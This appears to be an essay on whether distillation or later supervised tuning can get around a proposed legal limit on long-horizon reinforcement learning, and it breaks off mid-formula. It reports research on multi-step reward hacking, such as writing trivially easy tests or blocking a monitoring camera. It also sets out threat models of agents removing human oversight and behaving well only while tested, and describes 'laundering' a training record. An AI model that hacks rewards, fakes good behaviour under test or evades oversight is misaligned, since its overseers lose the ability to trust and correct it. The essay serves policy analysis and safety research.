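# Distillation and later supervised tuning as ways around limits on reinforcement learning

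## What a limit on reinforcement learning would restrict, and two ways around it

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Developers use it to turn language models into agents, which take many actions in a row (reading files, running commands, editing code) to finish a job. Some researchers think reinforcement learning is too dangerous to allow in very capable systems when the reward depends on a result that arrives only after a long chain of actions. They want a training limit, meaning a rule or pledge that restricts the training objectives developers may use.

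A limit on reinforcement learning restricts how a model is trained, and a developer could try to get around it in two ways. The developer could train one model with the restricted method, then train a second model to imitate its outputs, which is called distillation. Or the developer could give the first model a little more supervised training on innocuous data. In both cases, the most recent training run would look acceptable. Whether either method works depends on which effects of the reinforcement learning remain after the distillation or extra training.

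### How a model learns to repair software

An agent might have 200 steps to repair a broken software project. At each step it reads what is in front of it, reasons a little and takes one action, such as opening a file or changing a line. After step 200, a set of tests runs on the project. The agent earns a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise, with no grades for individual steps.

This is close to real practice. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software agents that take tens or hundreds of actions per attempt and receive a single pass-or-fail verdict at the end. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including observations, reasoning, actions and tool results.

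The agent begins as a language model that has been pretrained to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Pretraining sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Supervised tuning then continues this next-token training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A developer might collect repairs by skilled programmers and train the model to reproduce them. During supervised tuning, the model makes no attempts of its own and receives no score.

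Reinforcement learning gives the model no example to copy, so the training signal has to come from comparing attempts. Suppose the agent tries the same repair eight times and succeeds twice. Cui and colleagues take each attempt's reward and subtract the average reward of the others. A successful attempt gets 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and a failed one gets 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. Every step of an attempt receives that attempt's number. Because this signal, called outcome reward, depends only on the result of the whole attempt, a pointless detour in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the edit that fixed the bug, and finding the right file is discouraged if the attempt fails.

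The alternative is to reward individual steps. Cui and colleagues do this in addition to rewarding the final result, by running the tests during the attempt as well as at the end. In their scheme, an edit that fixes half of the failing tests and breaks nothing else immediately receives a reward of 0.1, and the step just before it receives an extra 0.018 for having helped.

Horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which a reward can reinforce earlier actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set it out, the agent at step $i$ should choose the action that maximises the expected value of

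$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. In the repair example every reward is zero except the last, so the first action is credited with $\gamma^{199}$ of the final reward. That is all of it with $\gamma = 1$, about 0.14 of it with $\gamma = 0.99$, and less than a billionth with $\gamma = 0.9$. With $\gamma = 0$ the first action gets no credit, and the agent would learn nothing from the first 199 steps.

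(The phrase "time horizon" also has another use, which *The Horizon Gap* (2026) keeps apart from the length of a task: it is a measure of capability, the length of job, in human working time, that an agent can complete at some fixed rate of success. A training limit concerns the horizon of the reward.)

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind deliberately shortened the horizon. Their agent optimises only the reward for its current step, and an overseer provides the foresight by scoring how useful that step looks for the future. The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent combines several actions to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests and then wrote code that was judged by those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to score well by writing correct but trivially easy tests, and its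 code did badly on better, held-out tests. Under the short-horizon method, it scored lower but wrote better code. In another experiment, on a toy grid, an agent had to push one block into a hole while monitored by a camera. Under ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a later reproduction, reported a cheating rate of 91.5% under ordinary training and 0.0% under the short-horizon method.

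These demonstrations are small, and the language-model tasks had two steps each, far fewer than 200. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for today's systems, because an agent that learns only plans its overseer can follow will miss good plans its overseer can't follow. But two of their observations matter a great deal for anyone drafting a limit.

Rewarding steps is not enough to prevent cheating if the step rewards come from outcomes. When the overseer's score came from playing the attempt through to its end with a frozen model, the cheating returned. By that standard, the step rewards of Cui and colleagues would not qualify as a safeguard, since they come from running the tests. Cui and colleagues claim that their scheme prevents reward hacking, but the cases they give are narrow, such as an agent that breaks working code to earn a reward for repairing it. Also, a short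 horizon in training does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Pretraining works one token at a time and still produces models that write coherent paragraphs.

### Why some researchers want a limit

The best-known proposal is *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), including Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. They argue that an advanced system whose objective is to maximise its reward, and whose reward humans can withhold at some point, has a strong reason to take the humans out of the loop if it gets the chance. They extend this argument to what they call long-term planning agents generally, and conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable ones and that the resources needed to build them should be strictly controlled.

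Michael Cohen, the lead author, listed the assumptions behind the incentive argument in a September 2024 podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy. He assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and acts rationally under uncertainty, gathering information when the benefit outweighs the downside. He also assumes that the agent cannot rule out in advance that it would benefit from tampering with the source of its reward, that the downside of testing this is not extremely large, and that a successful takeover is possible. If all of these hold, an agent that is very good at maximising reward will have an incentive to remove whatever might interrupt the reward, including people.

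Cohen thinks that testing each system and banning only the ones that misbehave would fail for the systems that matter. A tester cannot give an agent a real opportunity to escape human control, because the agent might take it. A fake opportunity works only if the agent doesn't notice that it is fake, and an agent that does notice has every reason to behave well until deployment. We could therefore learn nothing about agents that can spot a test from years of good results on agents that can't.

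The testing argument seems the stronger of the two. The incentive argument depends on training with reward producing a system that pursues reward, and that is not assured. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin that always sat at the end of a video game level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Reward can therefore instil a goal other than reward itself, which weakens the prediction that the system will seek reward. This is little comfort, since the agent's goal was not the one the designers wanted either. Bengio and colleagues worry about long planning horizons whether the agent pursues reward or something else. They expect any plan to take control from humanity to be long and complex, and they list restricting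 an agent to short plans among the ways to reduce the danger.

Cohen also granted in the interview that the category is too broad. He said that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build only those. He described the language models of the time as technically reinforcement learners but weak ones, which owed their strength to imitating human text. That description is now dated, since by September 2026 Cui and colleagues were calling reinforcement learning on test results an important way of training software agents. Those agents may or may not be "sufficiently capable" in the proposal's sense.

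The interviewer read out the definition of a long-term planning agent. It is an algorithm "designed to produce plans" and to prefer whichever of two plans it expects to serve a given goal better "over a long time horizon".

The word "designed" refers to what a developer built the algorithm to do, which someone could check by looking at the training objective. "Produce", "prefer" and "expects" describe the finished system's behaviour, including what goes on inside it, whatever its history. "Over a long time horizon" describes the goal and could fit a reading based on either design or behaviour. The two readings agree for a model that came straight out of long-horizon reinforcement learning, which Cohen calls the central example. They can differ for a model that learned by copying such an agent, because its developer designed it to copy.

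On enforcement, Cohen leaned towards regulating how a system is designed. He spoke of stopping developers who build systems "explicitly designed to be maximally competent at pursuing long-term goals", estimating the computing power and training regime that a dangerous agent would need, and exempting pure imitations of humans. Other writers would regulate what the system does. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes treating agency as a measurable property and regulating it directly, and *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents by their autonomous sequences of actions. Regulators applying such rules would not need to know how a model was made, but they would depend on observing the system, so Cohen's objection about testing would apply.

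### What the law restricts now

News coverage up to the start of December 2026 mentions no law in force that restricts the type or horizon of the reward a developer may use. This is weaker evidence than reading the statutes would give, since reporters could have missed a clause. Still, the prominent rules and bills work by other means.

According to Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, the European Union's AI Act sets base duties for developers of all general-purpose models: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary. A developer could meet all these duties while training on 200-step outcome rewards.

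In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September 2026 that would ban artificial superintelligence and pause some advanced development in the meantime. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally counts a system as advanced if its training used at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause. This threshold applies regardless of the kind of reward used in training. Neither bill has become law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote on 1 December in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what form any effort on AI would take.

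So a limit on long-horizon outcome reward is for now a proposal, and its loopholes are easier to close before anyone writes it down.

### Models A, B and C

The repair agent (model A) began as a pretrained language model and then learned from outcome reward over 200 steps. A limit on reinforcement learning would forbid that second stage.

Model B comes from the first way around the limit. Its developer runs A on thousands of broken projects, keeps the trajectories that ended with the tests passing, and trains B, a different model, to reproduce them token by token. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and here A is the teacher and B is the student. B makes no attempts of its own during training and receives no reward.

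A developer could want model B for ordinary reasons, because successful trajectories are expensive to generate. *SPROUT* (2026) calls them scarce on long software tasks, where one minor error can spoil an entire attempt. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an agent that solved 39.0% of its test problems with one try at each and 58.4% with ten. Once someone has paid for the attempts, developers can train any number of student models on the text of the successful ones.

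The second way around the limit produces Model C, which is Model A after a round of supervised tuning on harmless chat, such as recipes, small talk and help with a letter to a landlord. In conversation, C might show no sign that it was once a repair agent. But the tuning started from A's weights, and it may have changed them a lot or hardly at all.

B was trained on A's text but has none of A's weights. C started from A's weights, and its last round of training included no repairs. The latest training record for either model would contain a collection of texts and an instruction to predict the next token, with no mention of a reward.

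Laundering means obtaining a model that has the properties a training limit was meant to prevent, but whose own latest training record shows only permitted objectives. Despite the name, it need not be intentional. A start-up can end up with a laundered model if it downloads a free collection of coding trajectories and trains on them, not knowing that A produced them. So can a company that tunes its agent on polite conversation because customers found the agent curt.

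The definition requires that something the limit was meant to prevent carry over to the new model. If B learned to fix software and acquired nothing of that kind, its record is incomplete but no laundering has taken place. Whether laundering has occurred therefore depends on what the limit was for. Cohen and colleagues fear a system that has both the ability to thwart human control and the disposition to do so. B might acquire A's ability to carry a plan through 200 steps without A's inclinations, whatever those are. C might keep both, or lose one and keep the other.

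This raises three separate questions. The first is what passes from A to B and what stays in C, which has to be settled by experiment. The second is what a rule should cover, which is a matter of judgement. A regulator may reasonably decide to cover B before the experiments are done, or to leave C alone because covering every later version would be too burdensome. The third is what anyone can check, which depends on records and on tests of finished models. Even if a rule were right to cover B, it would achieve little if nobody could tell B apart from a model that had learned the same repairs from human programmers.

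## How a student trained only by imitation acquires what reward taught its teacher

Model B learns to reproduce model A's successful repairs, after its developer has discarded the failed attempts. B's training lowers a number, the loss, which is the average negative log-probability that B assigns to A's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is a token that A wrote, $h_i$ is everything before it in the trajectory, $p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that B gives that token with its current weights $\theta$, and $N$ is the number of A's tokens. Tool output is part of $h_i$, but B normally isn't trained to predict it, since B will have to write only the commands. Suppose A opened a file at step 12, and B gave the first token of the file's name a probability of 0.01. That token contributes −log 0.01, or about 4.6. Once training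 has raised the probability to 0.9, it contributes about 0.1.

No reward appears in this formula. When A made eight attempts at a repair and two succeeded, A's training weighted each step by 0.86 or −0.29, depending on how the attempt ended. B's training weights every token equally. We could put the test results back into the formula by summing over all of A's attempts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\tau} R(\tau) \sum_{i \in \tau} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)$$

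where $\tau$ is one trajectory and $R(\tau)$ is 1 if the tests passed and 0 if they did not. The result is the same number, because the failed attempts drop out. But a developer who starts from the sorted file can compute the loss without ever knowing $R$. Reward shaped A, and success chose A's text, and B's objective records neither fact.

Because every token counts equally, B also copies the mistakes in A's successful attempts. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, dated 2027) describes an imaginary case in which a coding agent has to make a project run with a new version of a library. The agent replaces a removed function everywhere, sees the full test suite fail, undoes the change, writes a small wrapper instead and passes all the tests. A developer could cut the bad patch out of the trajectory before training,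 but then the student would never see how to recover from a mistake.

Imitation can also teach a weak model things that outcome reward can't, because the model has to succeed occasionally before reward can teach it anything. If a model fails all eight attempts at a repair, every attempt scores the same as the average of the others, so the training signal is zero. A student that copies a successful trajectory gets a signal on every token, even if it would never have found the repair by itself.

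### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The founding example for reasoning models is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek took a large pretrained model and rewarded it for correct final answers to problems in mathematics, code and logic, and also for laying out its reasoning in the right format. During this training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then built R1, whose reasoning was easier to read, from the same base model by alternating supervised tuning with reinforcement learning.

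The students were six smaller open models, which DeepSeek tuned on about 800,000 samples for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning. Roughly 600,000 of the samples were reasoning problems with worked answers. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem from a version of R1 partway through its training and kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 or so covered things like writing, translation and factual questions, and came partly from the training data of an earlier DeepSeek model.

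To see whether the students would have done better with reward, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base of its 32-billion-parameter student, directly by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. This model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled one scored 72.6%. The distilled model also scored higher on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems (57.2% against 40.2%), and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (62.1% against 55.0%).

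The teacher's starting score is a better guide to what reward contributed than the 25.6-point gap on AIME, which also reflects that R1 is far larger than its student and has more knowledge. The base model that became R1 scored 15.6% before reinforcement learning, so its examples could hardly have taught a student to score 72.6%. Most of the student's gain must therefore depend, directly or indirectly, on how reward changed the teacher.

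Imitation also takes less computing. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 101,000 GPU-hours for the first reward-trained model, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for creating the supervised data. A developer barred from using reinforcement learning could skip the 142,000 hours spent on the two models and start from the finished text. The ban may also make little difference to small models. DeepSeek's early attempts to train a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, although it later had some success with a model of that size that specialised in mathematics.

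These samples contain almost no agentic work. They average about 5,400 tokens, and nearly all are a single question and answer. The reward reinforced long chains of reasoning, but not sequences of hundreds of actions in a changing environment.

### What the base model could already do

Perhaps reward taught the teacher nothing new and only made it do reliably what it could already do now and then. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k. They drew $k$ answers to each problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one was right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, its chance of solving it within $k$ tries is

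$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 256 tries. So if reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 from 2% to 80%, its pass@256 would rise by less than one percentage point.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models with one attempt per problem ($k=1$), but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. In one training run, the average success rate rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success, so the researchers read the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems in an easier benchmark. Of the 25 problems that the base model had solved, 24 had at least one valid line of reasoning.

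By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter student distilled from R1 stayed clearly above its base model across the range of $k$, and the researchers concluded that it had learned reasoning patterns new to it. If so, B's developer would gain more from training B to imitate A than from using the forbidden method on B. But this part of the study covers only one distilled model.

Other researchers have since disputed both parts of this conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compares DeepSeek's student with one that saw teacher answers only to questions the base model could already get right. It concludes that distillation expands the range of questions a student can answer by adding new knowledge, not new patterns of reasoning. This is consistent with R1's large size, and it means that any large teacher would produce some of the same gain, whether or not it was trained with reinforcement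 learning.

*RL-PLUS* (2025) accepts that reinforcement learning tends to shrink the set of problems a model can solve, and proposes a training method to counter this. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training may narrow the range but that prolonged training can widen it. The most direct challenge is *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which follows individual problems through training. The model became able to solve some problems it couldn't solve before, but overtraining made it lose others, so the total hid the gains. Restricting training to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above that of the base model on difficult benchmarks. The claim that reward can never add an ability therefore seems too strong, though reward often adds fewer abilities than the headline scores suggest.

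This dispute matters less for a training limit than it might seem, because reliability is worth restricting even if it is all that reward gives A. An agent becomes useful when its success rate on a 200-step repair rises from one in fifty to four in five. Reliability would also help an agent working against its operators, who might notice its failures. The DeepSeek students became much more reliable on a single try. The experiments by Yue and colleagues used mathematics, programming and visual puzzles without repeated interaction with an environment, which they name as one possible reason why training with reward led to so little discovery.

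### Long tasks with the teacher's reasoning hidden

The closest evidence to model B comes from Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) in *CoT-Proxy*. They wanted to teach a student to act over many steps without showing it the teacher's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before each action. To prevent distillation, companies such as OpenAI hide this reasoning from customers and return at most a summary.

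The students were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, with 4 and 32 billion parameters. Both could already reason well about single questions but were weak at long tasks. The two teachers were Qwen3.6-27B, an open model whose reasoning anyone can read, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, whose reasoning is hidden. The two environments were AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified. In AppWorld, an agent operates everyday apps for a user, for instance to find which artist appears most often in their playlists. In SWE-bench Verified, it fixes reported bugs in real software projects.

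In the simplest version, each training example contains the task, the history so far, an empty space where the reasoning would go, and the teacher's next action. The student learns to predict only the action. When the researchers test the student, they let it fill the space with its own reasoning. A second version adds a summary of the teacher's reasoning between the empty space and the action, and the student learns to predict both the summary and the action. The open teacher's summaries are one or two short sentences long. For Luna, the researchers used the summaries that OpenAI returns to any customer.

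Every update includes a few of the student's own earlier answers to mathematics and chat questions, to stop it from forgetting what it could do before. The objective, which again includes no reward, is the imitation loss on the teacher's tokens plus a penalty that grows as the student's predictions on those earlier answers move away from the predictions of its initial version. The penalty is an average KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

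In most of these experiments, the researchers didn't even filter the training data by success. On AppWorld, each teacher made three attempts at each of 90 training tasks, and the students trained on all 270 trajectories, presumably including many failures. The researchers discarded failures only for Luna's work on software, where they kept the 2,970 successful attempts out of 4,000.

These are the percentages of test tasks that the students completed:

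| What the student learned from | 4B, AppWorld | 4B, SWE-bench | 32B, AppWorld | 32B, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (initial student) | 7.3 | 2.7 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, actions only | 17.9 | 5.5 | 25.4 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, actions and full reasoning | 29.2 | 3.9 | 27.8 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, actions and summaries | 34.5 | 15.1 | 29.8 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, actions only | 35.1 | 18.0 | 44.4 | 27.8 |
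| GPT-5.6 Luna, actions and summaries | 48.2 | 27.8 | 59.1 | 35.2 |

Training on actions alone improved every student, and adding summaries raised the scores further. With the open teacher, summaries worked at least as well as the full reasoning, although the difference was statistically significant only for the small student on SWE-bench. With Luna as its teacher, the small student went from about 7% to 48% on AppWorld and from about 3% to 28% on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench figures for Luna's students come from single runs on a much larger set of trajectories than the open teacher supplied, so the table doesn't allow a fair comparison of the two teachers on that benchmark.

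Hiding the reasoning therefore gives a company only limited protection. If OpenAI withheld the summaries too, the small student would still gain 27.8 points on AppWorld instead of 40.9. An imitator could make up some of the difference by having a model invent an explanation for each action. When Kopiczko and colleagues did this for the open teacher's actions, without showing the model the teacher's reasoning, the small student reached 29.0%, about two thirds of the way from its score with actions alone to its score with real summaries. A company also can't hide the actions of an agent that runs commands on a customer's computer, because the computer has to receive the commands to run them. It can only forbid customers to train on them, and imitation can work without the company's consent.

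A student trained only on its teacher's actions also shows little sign of the teacher in its reasoning. Students trained on the open teacher's full reasoning picked up its mannerisms, and in the first two turns of a task they opened 85% of their reasoning with "The user", as the teacher typically did. Students trained on actions alone kept their old habit of opening with "Okay", and an inspector looking for signs of a teacher in their reasoning would probably find none.

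The method is somewhat sensitive to what the examples contain. When the researchers left Luna's visible commentary in the actions-only examples, the small student scored 5.6% on AppWorld, slightly worse than before training. The students also still rely on their own reasoning. The larger student trained on summaries completed 21.7% of the SWE-bench tasks when it could reason first and 5.1% when it couldn't. So imitation seems to have taught it how to carry out a long task, while much of the thinking came from skills it already had. Reasoning models usually get such skills from reinforcement learning or from a teacher trained with it, and the experiment doesn't show how a student without that background would do.

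Kopiczko and colleagues don't describe how either teacher learned to act over long tasks. They call reinforcement learning the main route to that ability, so it is a reasonable guess that both teachers learned it that way. DeepSeek's students show that imitation passes on what reward taught when each attempt is one long answer. The AppWorld and SWE-bench students show that imitation also passes on competence at long tasks, whatever its source. It would be surprising if imitation failed to pass on what reward taught over long tasks, but this remains an inference because none of these studies tests it directly. A direct test would distil one student from a teacher before it was trained with outcome reward on long tasks and another from the same teacher afterwards, then compare the two students.

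### Where the transfer falls short

None of these students matched its teacher. Luna completes 89.3% of the AppWorld tasks and its best student 59.1%; on SWE-bench, the figures are 88.2% and 35.2%. R1 scores 79.8% on AIME 2024. Its Qwen students scored 28.9% with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion, 69.7% with 14 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion. Larger students did not always score higher, since a 70-billion-parameter one built on Meta's Llama instead of Qwen got 70.0%. Very small students can also gain little from good material. On SWE-bench, the open teacher's full reasoning raised the 32B student's score from 5.8% to 21.1% and the 4B student's only from 2.7% to 3.9%.

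A student also learns only what its examples cover. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the result of distillation depends on the quality of the teacher, the quantity of its reasoning and the mixture of data. DeepSeek warns that its dataset may limit a model's ability to hold longer conversations, because nearly all the examples are single exchanges. The AppWorld students were trained on AppWorld and took their long-task test there, and the SWE-bench students were trained and tested on software repair. The tests used new tasks, and in software repair new projects, but no one checked whether a student trained to repair software could also operate a user's apps.

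The best-known weakness of imitation is that errors compound. B trains on situations that A got itself into. If B makes a mistake that A would not have made, it lands in a situation its training text may never have shown, where it is more likely to make another. If B does the right thing 99% of the time at each step, and any mistake ruins the attempt, its chance of getting through 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

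B's chance of finishing a 200-step repair is about 0.13. To finish half of these repairs, B would have to get about 99.65% of steps right.

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the classical bound on this problem. Suppose that a task has $T$ steps, that each step can cost at most 1, and that the student departs from the teacher with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, as long as it is in situations the teacher would reach. The probability that its first departure comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon$. In the worst case, the student never recovers and pays the full cost for that step and all the later ones, which is $T - t + 1$. Adding this up over every step where the first departure could happen, the extra cost is at most

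$$\epsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \epsilon T^2$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the middle expression gives 5.05 for 100 steps and 20.1 for 200, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the possible cost. If the student could always recover after one bad step, the extra cost would be at most $\epsilon T$, which is 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.2 for 200.

The harm can grow with the square of $T$ when it accumulates at each step, as it would for an agent that goes on deleting files or spending money after a mistake. A repair judged only at the end can fail only once, so the extra chance of failure is at most $\epsilon T$. Small differences in accuracy per turn still become large differences in success on long tasks. On AppWorld, Luna took about 17 turns per task and scored 89.3%, while its 4B student took about 20 and scored 48.2%. If we assume for simplicity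 that any bad turn fails the task and that all turns are equally hard, Luna got about 99.3% of turns right and its student about 96.4%. At those rates, they would complete about 52% and 2% of 100-turn tasks.

These figures are probably too pessimistic about students in general, because real agents can recover from mistakes. Error messages and failed tests reveal problems, and trajectories like the one with the bad library patch show a teacher correcting its mistakes. But those are A's mistakes, and B will make different ones. A model trained with outcome reward has an advantage here because it practises on its own attempts, including its mistakes. B's developer can give B some of this practice without rewarding the result by using on-policy distillation, in which B writes the attempts and A scores each token.

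## Where imitation ends and reinforcement learning begins

On-policy distillation is hard to classify because the student model writes its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, but learns from a teacher, as in imitation. Several other methods also fall between the two, and a method's name doesn't reliably indicate its effect.

In the clearest example, which involves no teacher, a developer lets a model attempt 100 repairs, discards the 80 that fail and trains the same model to reproduce the 20 that pass. The developer could truthfully call this supervised tuning, but the first update moves the weights in the same direction as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

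### Why copying your own successes is reinforcement learning

Let $p_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces the trajectory $\tau$. With $R(\tau)$ as before, the model's success rate is

$$\rho(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

Reinforcement learning moves the weights along the gradient of $\rho$, which is the direction that raises the success rate fastest. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, this policy gradient is

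$$\nabla\rho(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)$$

Now take the imitation loss. If the weights $\theta_0$ produced the attempts, a successful trajectory makes up a share $p_{\theta_0}(\tau)/\rho(\theta_0)$ of the filtered file, and a failed one makes up none of it. The loss per attempt is therefore

$$\ell(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\rho(\theta_0)}\sum_\tau p_{\theta_0}(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\log p_\theta(\tau)$$

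Training moves the weights along $-\nabla\ell$. At the starting point, where $\theta = \theta_0$, the two sums are identical, so

$$\nabla\rho(\theta_0) = \rho(\theta_0)\,\bigl(-\nabla\ell(\theta_0)\bigr)$$

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that the policy gradient equals the success rate times the imitation gradient. Suppose that attempts 1 to 20 out of 100 succeed, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of attempt $i$. The policy gradient estimate is $\frac{1}{100}(g_1 + \dots + g_{20})$, because the failures' gradients are multiplied by zero. The imitation gradient, $\frac{1}{20}(g_1 + \dots + g_{20})$, points the same way but is five times as long. The developer can cancel this difference by using a fifth of the step size for imitation.

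In practice, reinforcement learning also uses failures. Under the rule that gave 0.86 and −0.29 in the repair example, each of the 20 successes would get a weight of about 0.81 and each of the 80 failures about −0.20. This changes the update from any single batch, but the average direction over many batches stays the same, and the updates are less noisy. *RL in Name Only* (2025) similarly argues that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, reduces to weighted supervised learning on successes and failures when pass-or-fail rewards are spread evenly over tokens.

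The equality is exact only for the first update. After that the model has changed, and further training on the old file pulls it towards the old model's behaviour in its successful attempts, which is a fixed target. Suppose the model starts half of its repairs by reading the failing test, and 30% of those succeed. It starts the other half by editing at once, and 10% of those succeed. Of the 20 successes in 100 attempts, 15 began with reading. A model that copied the successes perfectly would read first 75% of the time and succeed 25% of the time. If the developer repeated the procedure with fresh attempts from each new model, the share that began with reading would rise to 90% and then 96%, and the success rate to 28% and then 29.3%. None of these losses includes a reward, but the model is converging on the behaviour that a reward for success would reinforce.

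Russo shows that perfect copying of this kind never lowers the success rate, and that the gain depends on how much the choice of action matters. In one of his examples, a model picks each of two options half the time, and the options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round raises the model's success rate from 50% to 50.005%. The model would pick the better option 99% of the time only after about 230 rounds.

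### From one round to many

B's developer filters A's attempts, so the equality doesn't hold for B. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the result, in which B learns from an altered version of A that gives only correct answers. If A read the failing test first in half of its repairs, with the success rates above, a model that copied its successes perfectly would do so in three quarters of its own. The filter thus adds one round of selection by outcome to whatever A had already learned from reward, and without it outcomes would play no part in B's own training.

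Repeated rounds of filtering the learner's own attempts and training on them are often called expert iteration. STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a well-known version for reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning, the developer keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the model trains on it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) uses the same formula for filtered training whether the attempts come from the learner or from another model.

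There is no natural boundary between reinforcement learning and supervised tuning here, because the developer can collect new attempts more or less often. If the model generates new attempts before every update, the procedure is REINFORCE, a classic policy gradient algorithm. If the model generates one large batch and the developer trains it on that batch for a long time, the procedure looks like ordinary supervised tuning.

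A single round of supervised tuning after reinforcement learning may do little to improve a model's reasoning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes such a round for the larger Qwen3 models, which had already been through reinforcement learning for reasoning. The team included the reward-trained model's own filtered answers in the data to protect its reasoning while teaching it to answer without reasoning first. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 83.8% to 81.9% at this stage, so the round preserved most of what the model had learned through reinforcement learning but didn't add to it.

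### Labelling attempts instead of discarding them

A developer can also keep the failed attempts and label them as failures. The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains on sequences in which each step is labelled with its return, the total reward from that step on. At test time, the user supplies a high return and the model generates the actions that tend to go with it.

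In the repair example, the developer would train on all 100 attempts, each headed "passed" or "failed". Of the 20 that passed, 15 began with reading the test. A model that had learned the pattern perfectly would therefore read the test first 75% of the time when given the heading "passed", the same rate as if the developer had trained only on the passing attempts. The loss is next-token prediction on everything in the file, including the outcome, which is part of the text.

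When returns can take many values, the developer has to choose which ones count as success, and this choice can go wrong in the same way as a badly designed reward. Russo simulates 100 options, of which one reliably returns about 0.9 and the rest average 0.5 but vary widely. A fairly high threshold for success favours the reliable option, but if the threshold is too high, it favours options that occasionally give very high returns by chance, and average performance falls.

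### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation counters B's compounding errors: at each token of B's own attempt, A gives its probabilities for what should come next. Using the form given by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*, B minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v} p_\theta(v \mid h_t)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(v \mid h_t)}{p_A(v \mid h_t)}\right]$$

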